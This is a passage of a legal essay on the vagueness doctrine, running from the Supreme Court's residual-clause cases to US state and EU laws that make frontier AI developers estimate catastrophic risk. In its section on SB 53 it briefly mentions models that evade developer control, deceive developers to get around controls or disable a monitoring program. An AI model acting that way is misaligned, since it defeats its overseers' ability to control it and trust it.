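In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the list in the Armed Career Criminal Act had failed to cure the clause's vagueness but had not caused it. If the list had been the cause, the Court could have kept the clause and told judges to ignore the list. She reasoned that the focus on force made little difference because the hard step was imagining what the offender did. Once a judge had pictured a crime likely to lead to a shooting, an injury was easy to predict.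 The time limit excluded only unusual cases, such as a burglar who leaves a booby trap that later knocks out the homeowner, because the danger in an ordinary crime arises while the crime is going on.

The two remaining features, the imagined ordinary case and the undefined amount of risk, were the ones Kagan considered decisive. She saw no real difference between a "substantial" risk and a "serious potential" one, and wrote that distinguishing them would be "slicing the baloney mighty thin". Lower courts had already split over whether section 16(b) covered car burglary, statutory rape, evading arrest and residential trespass.

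Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the fifth vote and wrote separately, partly to argue that civil laws must generally give the same fair notice as criminal ones. He also asked how a judge could identify the ordinary kidnapping, which might involve throwing someone into a car trunk or a parent without custody collecting a child from daycare. Statistics would not settle this, because the judge would still have to choose between figures for the neighborhood, the state and the whole country, and decide whether to allow for new technology as thieves moved from guns to computers. The escape figures in *Chambers* had already shown how much such choices matter.

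Gorsuch also responded to Thomas's historical argument. Early judges often said they were construing laws strictly, but he thought that in substance they were voiding vague ones. When a statute punished stealing "sheep, or other cattle", judges gave the word "cattle" no effect, and Parliament had to pass another law naming bulls, cows and oxen. Thomas replied that strict construction and voiding a law really are different, because a state may abolish the rule of lenity by statute, as many have, but not a constitutional rule.

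#### The dissents in Dimaya

Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined the majority in *Johnson*, dissented with Kennedy, Thomas and Alito. He thought *Johnson* rested on the sum of the clause's uncertainties and that Kagan had relied on only some of them. He pointed out that Scalia had used the word "critically" when explaining that a judge had to picture not only the criminal's behavior but also what happened next. Under section 16(b), picturing the behavior was enough. Roberts also quoted Scalia's comparison with shades of red, which made sense only if the list of crimes mattered.

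Roberts argued that several hard cases were easy under section 16(b). The Justices had disagreed in *Johnson* about whether possessing a sawed-off shotgun was dangerous enough, but section 16(b) plainly did not cover it, because possessing a gun does not by its nature involve using force against anyone. In 2004, a unanimous Court had applied the same provision to drunk driving and held that it was not a crime of violence. Nobody in 2015 had proposed Kagan's alternative of telling judges to ignore the list, and Roberts thought it might have made the law cover more crimes, which only Congress may do.

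Roberts was right that Scalia's opinion gave the list some weight, and that *Johnson* did not declare every ordinary-case test void. His examples are also good, but they are crimes that rarely involve deliberate force. For burglary, the crime Dimaya had committed, removing the list does not help a judge decide whether the ordinary burglar meets anyone in the house. California's definition of burglary was especially broad, and according to Gorsuch it covered both armed intruders and door-to-door salesmen with shady products.

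Thomas agreed with Roberts and revived Alito's proposal from *Johnson* that judges look at what the defendant did instead of imagining an ordinary case. Kagan replied that the text of section 16(b) did not support this approach and that even the Government had not asked for it.

### A clause about the crime on trial

The Government asked for it the following year. Section 924(c) of the federal criminal code adds at least five years, and sometimes much more, to the sentence of anyone who uses or carries a gun during a "crime of violence". Congress had copied the definition of that phrase almost word for word from section 16. But section 924(c) applies to a crime that prosecutors charge in the same case, so the jury can hear evidence about what happened.

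Maurice Davis and Andre Glover robbed a string of gas stations in Texas. A jury found that each had twice violated section 924(c) by brandishing a short-barreled shotgun, once in connection with robbery and once with conspiracy to rob. These two counts added 35 years to each man's sentence, bringing Davis's to more than 50 years and Glover's to more than 41. The robbery count was secure because force is part of the definition of robbery, but the conspiracy count depended on the residual clause because conspiracy is only an agreement.

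In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Government conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that the clause was void if judges had to imagine an ordinary conspiracy. It proposed that a jury should decide instead whether the defendants' own conduct had created a substantial risk of force. Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, agreed that this reading would cure the vagueness and avoid the difficulties of reconstructing an old crime, since the prosecution already had to prove the current one to a jury.

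But the majority held that Congress had not written such a law. The clause referred to an offense that "by its nature" involves a risk, and a thing's nature is what it is normally like. The word "offense" appeared once and governed both halves of the definition, and everyone agreed that in the half about force it meant the crime as the law defines it. The Government's reading would also have produced odd results elsewhere in the code. Courts would have looked at the facts if someone gave a gun to another person for use in a crime of violence, but at the ordinary case if someone gave a handgun to a minor for the same purpose.

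Gorsuch also objected on practical grounds that if juries looked at the facts, nearly every felony committed with a gun might fall under section 924(c). The section had once applied to guns used in any federal felony, but Congress narrowed it to crimes of violence in 1984. The Government's lawyer said that selling counterfeit handbags while armed would not be a crime of violence. Gorsuch asked why not, since the seller presumably knew the risks of the trade and had chosen to carry a gun.

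The Government's last argument was that courts should adopt any reasonable reading that saves a statute. Gorsuch answered that the Court had sometimes narrowed a criminal law to save it, but nobody had found a case in which it had widened one. The Government's reading would have widened the law to punish people who violently committed crimes that are not normally violent. The vagueness rule forbids courts from punishing people under a law that had not clearly warned them.

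Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined in full and Roberts in most parts. He argued that *Johnson* and *Dimaya* were irrelevant to this kind of law. The Court had told judges to ignore the facts of old convictions because the records were unreliable and because the Sixth Amendment reserves certain findings for juries. Neither reason, he argued, applied to a crime on trial. He quoted an appeals judge who said that an ordinary person, asked whether a particular crime was dangerous, would say, "tell me how it went down". Kavanaugh also wrote that the law had caused little trouble in tens of thousands of prosecutions, and warned that thousands of people who had committed violent gun crimes might leave prison early.

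Kavanaugh cited dozens of statutes to show that risk standards are normal in criminal law. In New York, for example, it is a crime to recklessly engage in conduct that "creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury". Gorsuch thought the examples supported his own position, because they mostly punished people who create a risk, or who act in circumstances that create one, and none used the words "by its nature". To him, this showed that legislatures knew how to make juries look at the facts. He added that Congress could still do so here, for instance by covering any felony that "based on the facts underlying the offense, involved a substantial risk" of force.

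Kavanaugh's point about old convictions explains well why the Court first adopted the categorical approach. His reading would have produced a more sensible law, but it is harder to reconcile with the words "by its nature". The dispute was about what the statute meant, and both sides accepted that Congress may punish people for creating a substantial risk and let a jury decide whether they did.

### Which features mattered

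The three clauses that the Court struck down differed in most respects.

| | *Johnson* | *Dimaya* | *Davis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of risk | "serious potential risk" | "substantial risk" | "substantial risk" |
| Risk of what | Injury | Force | Force |
| List of example crimes | Yes | No | No |
| Limited to the time of the crime | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crime that the judge had to classify | Earlier conviction | Earlier conviction | Crime charged in the same case |
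| Judge had to imagine an ordinary case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The list of crimes, the word "potential" and the possibility of injury long after the crime all made the first clause vaguer, but a clause could be void without them. The age of the conviction also did not matter. All three clauses required a judge to imagine an ordinary case and decide, without any fixed threshold, whether it was risky enough.

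It is less certain that a law must have both features, the imagined ordinary case and the undefined risk threshold, to be void. Gorsuch wrote in *Davis* that criminal punishment cannot "depend on a judge's estimation of the degree of risk" in an imagined ordinary case, a sentence that does not mention the threshold. But Kagan had named the undefined threshold as the second fatal feature in *Dimaya*. None of the three decisions involved a law that fixed a number, such as a 5 percent chance of injury, but still required judges to imagine the ordinary crime. A number would probably not help much if judges could not agree on which crimes to count. It is clearer that an imprecise threshold is acceptable when it applies to real conduct, because the Court said so in all three cases.

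### California's felony-murder rule

The clauses in *Johnson*, *Dimaya* and *Davis* all classified crimes as violent or nonviolent. If the reasoning in those cases applied only to such clauses, it would threaten few other laws that depend on risk. Prisoners in California tried to extend that reasoning to a rule for deciding whether someone was guilty of murder.

Murder normally requires malice, such as an intent to kill. Under California's second-degree felony-murder rule, a court could infer malice if someone died as a result of a felony that was "inherently dangerous" to human life, even if the defendant intended no harm. Judges decided whether the felony was dangerous by considering it in the abstract, without regard to how the defendant had committed it.

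In *Why California's Second-Degree Felony-Murder Rule is Now Void for Vagueness*, the law professor Evan Lee argued that *Johnson* made the rule unconstitutionally vague. California's courts did not always describe their test as a search for the ordinary case, but Lee thought the wording made no difference because the test was still abstract. He proposed that the state's supreme court adopt the approach used everywhere else in the country and ask whether the actual facts made a death foreseeable. A federal crime that Kavanaugh cited in *Davis* similarly depends on what the defendant did. It consists of creating "a substantial risk of harm to human life" while illegally making drugs.

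In *Henry v. Spearman* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered whether Shedrick Henry, who had already lost one federal challenge to his second-degree murder conviction, could bring another based on *Johnson*. California argued that *Johnson* depended on features of the Armed Career Criminal Act that the state's murder rule lacked. The court gave Henry permission because it was at least plausible that *Johnson* reached further, but it did not decide whether the murder rule was void.

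California's own courts were less receptive. Gregory White had been convicted of murder after a fellow conspirator died of burns from making methamphetamine. In April 2019, the California Court of Appeal (2019) denied his petition, finding no unconstitutional vagueness in his conviction on the record before it. It did not decide whether the rule as a whole was void. Earlier that month, in *People v. Frandsen*, another division of the same court had upheld the rule against a challenge based on *Johnson*.

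Raphael (2019), dissenting in *In re White*, objected that White's guilt had depended on an abstract question "that had nothing to do with his actions." The trial court had to decide whether making methamphetamine was dangerous in general, which is close to what judges had done under the residual clause. Raphael also criticized the use of expert evidence to answer that question. The court had acknowledged in an earlier methamphetamine case that new testimony could change whether a felony counted as dangerous. The same act might therefore support a murder conviction in one case and not in the next because one side had found better experts.

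A published appeals court ruling that a particular felony is inherently dangerous gives some warning to people who later commit that felony, but less than a statute that names the felony, because better evidence may later undo the ruling. The Supreme Court had also published rulings on four crimes under the residual clause, yet it still struck the clause down because those rulings gave so little help with other crimes.

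Before these decisions, the California legislature had already changed the law for other reasons. Senate Bill 1437, effective January 1, 2019, stopped courts from inferring malice solely from participation in a crime. The remaining felony-murder rule covers only felonies named in the first-degree murder statute. Except in some cases where the victim is a police officer, it applies to the actual killer, people who helped with the killing and intended it, and major participants in the felony who acted "with reckless indifference to human life". The bill did not address *Johnson*, and the Court of Appeal held that it had not made White's vagueness claim moot.

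## What AI laws ask developers to estimate

American legislators have tried two ways to stop AI models from contributing to disasters such as a biological attack. One bans companies from releasing a model that is too dangerous. The other lets the company decide whether to release a model but requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing the danger. California's legislature passed a release ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in 2025, but the state replaced it within months. Both states then adopted publication laws, and Illinois followed with one that also requires outside audits.

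Release bans and publication laws both require companies to estimate risk, but a mistaken estimate has different consequences under each. A company violates a release ban if it releases a model that it wrongly believes is safe enough. Under a publication law, it is mainly liable for departing from its plan or misleading the public, and a mistaken estimate is not in itself a violation.

### Computing power and revenue

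Some parts of these laws require no estimate of risk. Each state law applies only to developers of very large models, and each measures size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, with a threshold of 10^26. A company can tell from its own records whether a model exceeds the threshold, often before training starts, because it has to plan and pay for the computers.

The laws also set dollar thresholds that spare smaller companies. California's 2024 bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, and New York's first law used the same figure. The later laws put most of their duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Akerman estimated that the Illinois version would cover perhaps a dozen companies.

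California's current law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department must aim for simple definitions that companies can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify. The legislature set no such aim for the definition of catastrophic risk.

A model below a size threshold may still be dangerous, just as a car below the posted speed limit may be. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that smaller developers might need further legislation. The threshold also determines only which companies have duties, so a developer may be certain that a law covers it and still not know what the law requires.

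### Bans on releasing a dangerous model

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have barred developers from releasing a large model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing or complying with the law.

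Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It did not specify how many deaths or injuries counted as mass casualties.

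Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. To apply the ban, its developer would have had to judge how many people might try, whether they could manage the laboratory work, and whether the model's safeguards would stop them. What they could learn elsewhere would also have mattered, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without such a model. The developer would then have had to decide whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable", a word the bill did not define. The ban therefore involved both measurement uncertainty and threshold uncertainty.

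Other parts of the bill gave more guidance. Developers had to take "reasonable care" over their safeguards, and the bill listed four considerations for judging whether they had:

- the quality of the company's safety plan;
- whether the company followed it;
- how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models; and
- how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks.

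A court can examine all of these without knowing the true odds of a disaster. But the ban itself did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it would have applied even to a company that tested its model thoroughly and reached the wrong conclusion. A court might have treated a risk as reasonable if the company had taken proper care, but the bill did not require this reading.

Before release, a developer also had to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The "reasonably capable" standard is closer to a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do in tests rather than how likely it is to cause harm. For example, a model may be capable of helping a terrorist even if no terrorist ever uses it.

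The bill required companies to write their safety plans "in an objective manner", with enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the company had complied, although the bill's own ban was less precise than that.

California's attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If none of those harms had occurred, the penalty would have depended on another judgment of risk. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order.

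New York legislators passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm more precisely than California had, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The act had no catch-all for other grave harms. It did not define "unreasonable" and lacked California's list of considerations for judging a developer's care.

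The RAISE Act also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Harm they caused counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The other person's conduct also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did, which gave the developer another likelihood to estimate. This requirement could have narrowed the ban considerably, because it is easy to foresee that a terrorist might misuse a model but much harder to show that any one release will probably lead to such misuse.

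The penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general did not have to show that anyone had been hurt. Gluck described the ban as "strict liability", which usually means liability without fault, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The term is partly right because the ban required neither intent nor carelessness, but a company could still have argued that its precautions made the risk reasonable.

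Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, so the ban was probably in force for about a week.

### Laws that make developers publish a plan

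California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

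- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives figures for the harm but not for its probability. It does not define "material", so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 51 people might or might not qualify.

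This matters less than it would in a ban, because SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" rather than forbidding them to create a catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model. The state does not set the thresholds. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

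The wording of the company's framework therefore largely determines how much a court would have to estimate. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent on a particular test of biological knowledge. A court could check that promise against the score and the safeguards. If the company promises only to keep risk "acceptably low", the court faces much the same problem as under a ban, although the company chose the words. The company can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

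#### Where SB 53 still requires judgments of risk

Developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an honest statement may still break the law if it was unreasonable. But a company that made a careful estimate that turned out to be wrong should be exempt. In most cases a court could look at what the company knew and how it reached its conclusion, without working out the correct probability itself.

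In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader worried that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would discourage companies from discussing the subject at all. Another replied that the law also requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk assessments. That is a good answer for official documents, but companies can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts.

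Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that catches a model disabling a monitoring program would have to decide whether the episode shows that a catastrophe is materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

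SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but they do not have to be right. A court would ask whether the belief had a reasonable basis, which is easier to decide than how large the danger was.

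The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty section mentions only large developers, although the rule on misleading statements and the duty to report incidents also apply to frontier developers with lower revenue.

#### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the first RAISE Act and replaced it with a text that is close to California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The new version has no release ban. It requires slightly more explanation than SB 53, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it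 did.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules. These could clarify what developers must report, though the office may also add reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, which requires no estimate of risk, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

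Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), gives large developers until January 1, 2028, to adopt and publish their frameworks. It defines catastrophic risk as California's law does and has the same good-faith exception.

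The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit, also from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, and describes and explains any material deviations. These duties do not require the auditor to estimate the chance of catastrophe separately.

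An auditor can check a specific commitment much more easily than a loose one. SB 1047 would have required companies to write plans that outsiders could check, but SB 53 and SB 315 have no equivalent rule. A company in Illinois could therefore make its audit less informative by promising little that anyone can measure. It would still have to publish its framework, where critics could read it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What someone must estimate | Who judges it | How much risk is too much | Maximum civil penalty |
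|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Chance that a model will cause or enable a critical harm | Developer, then a court | "Unreasonable" | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced in March 2026 | Chance of a critical harm from deploying a model | Developer, then a court | "Unreasonable" | $10 million, then $30 million |
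| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer sets its own thresholds | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 version | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Developer sets its own thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | Developer sets its own thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million |

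The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under all five laws, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for the penalties in the table.

### The European Union and Congress

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further than the American publication laws because it requires developers to reduce risk as well as describe how they manage it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the developer can argue otherwise.

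Systemic risk in the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws. It covers large-scale effects on the European market, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The act also does not specify how much risk may remain after a company has taken precautions. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American vagueness rule does not apply to European law, but a developer that sells in both places still has to make the European estimates.

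The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026 but not enacted, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Because the ban depends on what a system is or can do, a company might not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. It would still have to determine whether its system had each trait, and a loosely worded definition could be as hard to apply as "unreasonable risk".

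Two House members, one from each party, have also released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would bar states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. If Congress passed it, the state laws on frontier developers could lose much of their force.

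### Why legislators gave up the bans

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not call the bill vague. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He then convened a group of experts, and legislators drew on their report for SB 53. The report emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices.

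The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also lists the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53. These are the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, safety requirements before training, yearly audits, and penalties tied to the cost of computation. The list does not mention the ban on unreasonable risk, which legislators also dropped. That omission suggests that the ban's wording was not the center of the dispute.

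According to the Assembly committee, supporters of SB 53 made further changes while it was before the legislature, narrowing the bill to answer opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last two changes make the law easier to apply, whether or not vagueness was the reason for them. A company can tell more easily that someone has been injured than that the risk of injury has risen.

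Hochul came closer to a vagueness objection. In a memorandum on the first RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was objecting to unclear drafting in the act's obligations generally, and did not claim that they violate due process. Besides clarifying the text, the amendments removed the ban, cut the penalties by 90% and brought New York's law into line with California's.

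There were also practical reasons to prefer publication laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A company can revise its own tests as models improve, while a legislature might need years to rewrite a statute.

Concern about constitutional challenges probably played some part in Illinois. Akerman described SB 315 as deliberately modest, designed to avoid the legal and political trouble that state AI laws attract. Colorado, for example, had recently repealed SB 24-205, its law on discrimination by AI systems, before it took effect, after the AI company xAI sued and the federal government joined the case. Akerman thought the drafters of SB 315 had been especially careful about free speech, because the law makes companies publish information. Industry groups complained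 that Illinois lacked clear standards for audits, but these accounts don't show that fear of a vagueness ruling led any of the three states to choose a publication law.

The California and New York legislatures both stated in the findings of their publication laws that public safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but neither made such care a duty. Either law therefore allows a company to release a model it has assessed as dangerous, unless the company's own framework forbids the release.

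## The case that AI risk duties are too vague

The vagueness argument is strongest against a release ban like the ones California and New York gave up. Those bans had both of the uncertainties in *Johnson*, because they did not specify how to measure the risk or how much risk was unreasonable.

A developer would also have less evidence than judges had under the residual clause. Judges could look up injury figures for a few crimes, such as prison escapes, but the clause was still void. Nobody has killed large numbers of people with a virus that an AI model helped make, so there are no past attacks from which to calculate a rate. A developer would have to rely on tests of the model, expert opinion and assumptions about terrorists. Two careful teams could combine these differently and reach very different answers.

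Much of an AI model's danger depends on what strangers do with it after release. In *Johnson*, Thomas and Alito disagreed about the danger of a sawed-off shotgun, which depended on what a single owner would do next, whereas a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users.

Under both bans, developers also had to exclude some kinds of harm to which a model added little. To identify those harms, a developer has to compare what happens if it releases the model with what happens if it does not, and it can observe only one of these outcomes.

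A vague ban also gives the attorney general wide discretion. Almost any powerful model poses some risk of disaster, so the attorney general could sue one company and ignore a rival with a similar product. After an attack, a court might struggle to believe that the risk had been only one in a million.

### Two businesses and the price they could lawfully charge

The Supreme Court dealt with similar difficulties before *Connally*, in two cases about prices.

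Kentucky prosecuted the International Harvester Company for agreeing with other manufacturers to sell harvesters above their "real value". Courts in three counties convicted and fined the company. The offense came from three laws. An 1890 statute banned agreements to fix prices. The state's 1891 constitution required legislators to stop trusts from pushing prices above or below real value. A 1906 law, passed after tobacco growers complained that buyers had combined against them, let farmers pool their crops to get a better price. Kentucky's highest court read these laws together to mean that businesses could combine to control prices unless they aimed at or produced a price above or below real value. It defined real value as "the market value under fair competition, and under normal market conditions."

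The company therefore had to work out what its machines would have sold for if the combination had never existed and nothing else had upset the market. Its prices had risen by 10 to 15 percent since 1902, while its witnesses testified that materials had risen by 20 to 25 percent and labor by 27.5 percent. The company could not rely on the price of materials to justify its increase, because it got them more cheaply through a subsidiary, and the savings from combining supposedly outweighed all of its higher costs.

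In *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the value of something in a real market is a fact and usually not very hard to discover, but that its price in "an imaginary world" was "a problem that no human ingenuity could solve." To estimate that price, the company had to imagine more competition than there was and remove other abnormal influences, while keeping any benefits the combination had brought to the public. It also had to imagine different buyers, because what people will pay depends on the society they live in.

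A year earlier, in *Nash*, the Court had upheld a ban on undue restraints of trade, although businesses had to judge for themselves what was undue. Holmes explained that *Nash* concerned actual conditions, where precedents and familiar practice made it fairly easy to stay on the safe side. Kentucky's manufacturers had no such help, and they could not avoid the problem by doing nothing, since a business has to sell its goods. Holmes concluded that the state was demanding "gifts that mankind does not possess."

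An AI company deciding whether a release would add to the risk of an attack must, like International Harvester, imagine a world that does not exist. The case is probably the best precedent for opponents of a release ban, though the resemblance is incomplete. A developer can test whether its model explains how to grow a virus, while International Harvester could not test anything in the market it had to imagine. A developer can also hold a model back, but Holmes's remark that businesses must sell their goods suggests that this is not a complete answer for a company whose business is selling access to models.

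The Cohen Grocery Company of St. Louis faced a simpler problem when prosecutors accused it of selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50, or roughly 20 cents a pound. A federal law of 1917, amended in 1919, made it a crime to willfully make "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" for necessities, punishable by up to two years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both. The company knew its exact price but had to work out whether that price was unreasonable. Congress had not specified whether to judge it against the wholesale price, other grocers' prices or the usual profit.

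In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Company* (1921), Chief Justice Edward White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the section "forbids no specific or definite act." He considered it equivalent to a law that punished any act harmful to the public interest if a judge and jury thought it unreasonable. Lower-court judges who conscientiously tried to apply the section had reached conflicting results. The Court held the section too vague even though it contained the word "willfully."

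The Court also refused to relax the rule even though the war had not officially ended. White held that a state of war does not suspend the constitutional guarantees on which the grocer relied. Opponents of AI risk duties can similarly argue that the size of a possible catastrophe does not excuse loose drafting.

The two cases also help opponents because *Johnson* left open whether a law would be void if only the estimate of risk, or only the amount of risk allowed, were uncertain. The Court struck down Kentucky's law because nobody could calculate the limit it defined, and Congress's law because it defined no limit, even though the grocer's price was certain. Setting the acceptable risk at, say, one in 10,000 might therefore not save a release ban if companies still had no way to tell whether a model exceeded it. A ban might also be void if companies could estimate the risk reliably but nobody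 could tell how much was unreasonable. However, both laws were criminal, and courts demand less precision of civil ones.

### Children's data and *NetChoice v. Bonta*

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a civil law, recently met the same objection. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022 to protect children's privacy and well-being online. It applies to businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect, and a federal judge eventually blocked all of it.

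On March 12, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* lifted much of that order but kept it in force against five rules because those rules were probably too vague. The ruling is preliminary, so NetChoice had to show only that it was likely to win on this point.

One of the five rules barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way that it knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or well-being. Three others restricted how businesses profiled children and collected, shared or reused their data, with exceptions for a business that could show a compelling reason why the practice was in "the best interests of children". The last rule restricted dark patterns, which are interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose. Among other things, a business could not use them to lead a child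 to do something that the business had reason to know was materially detrimental to the child.

California argued that "materially detrimental" meant meaningful harm. Its examples were using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. The judges regarded these as extreme cases and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, but the act gave no guidance on those. Clear examples were not enough to uphold the rules, much as they had not been enough to uphold the residual clause.

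The judges were also troubled that the rules referred to harm to "a child". A business with millions of young users could not predict every child's reaction, yet it might become liable because one of them reacted badly in a way that a regulator considered material.

#### One child and every child

The state defended "best interests" by arguing that California judges already use the phrase to decide who should have custody of a child. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the phrase is clear enough in family court, where a judge considers one child and hears evidence about that child's circumstances. California courts avoid fixed rules on custody because every family is different.

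An online business must decide in advance, without such evidence, whether a practice is good for "children", meaning every child who can use the service. The judges called this "something categorically different" and held that the phrase gave businesses too little notice when they had to apply it on that scale.

Opponents of AI risk duties can use this part of the opinion, because a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to judge its likely effects on a huge number of people before anything has happened. It cannot examine a particular user's plans, as a jury could after an attack. The *Johnson* Court had similarly distinguished between judging what one offender did and judging a crime in general.

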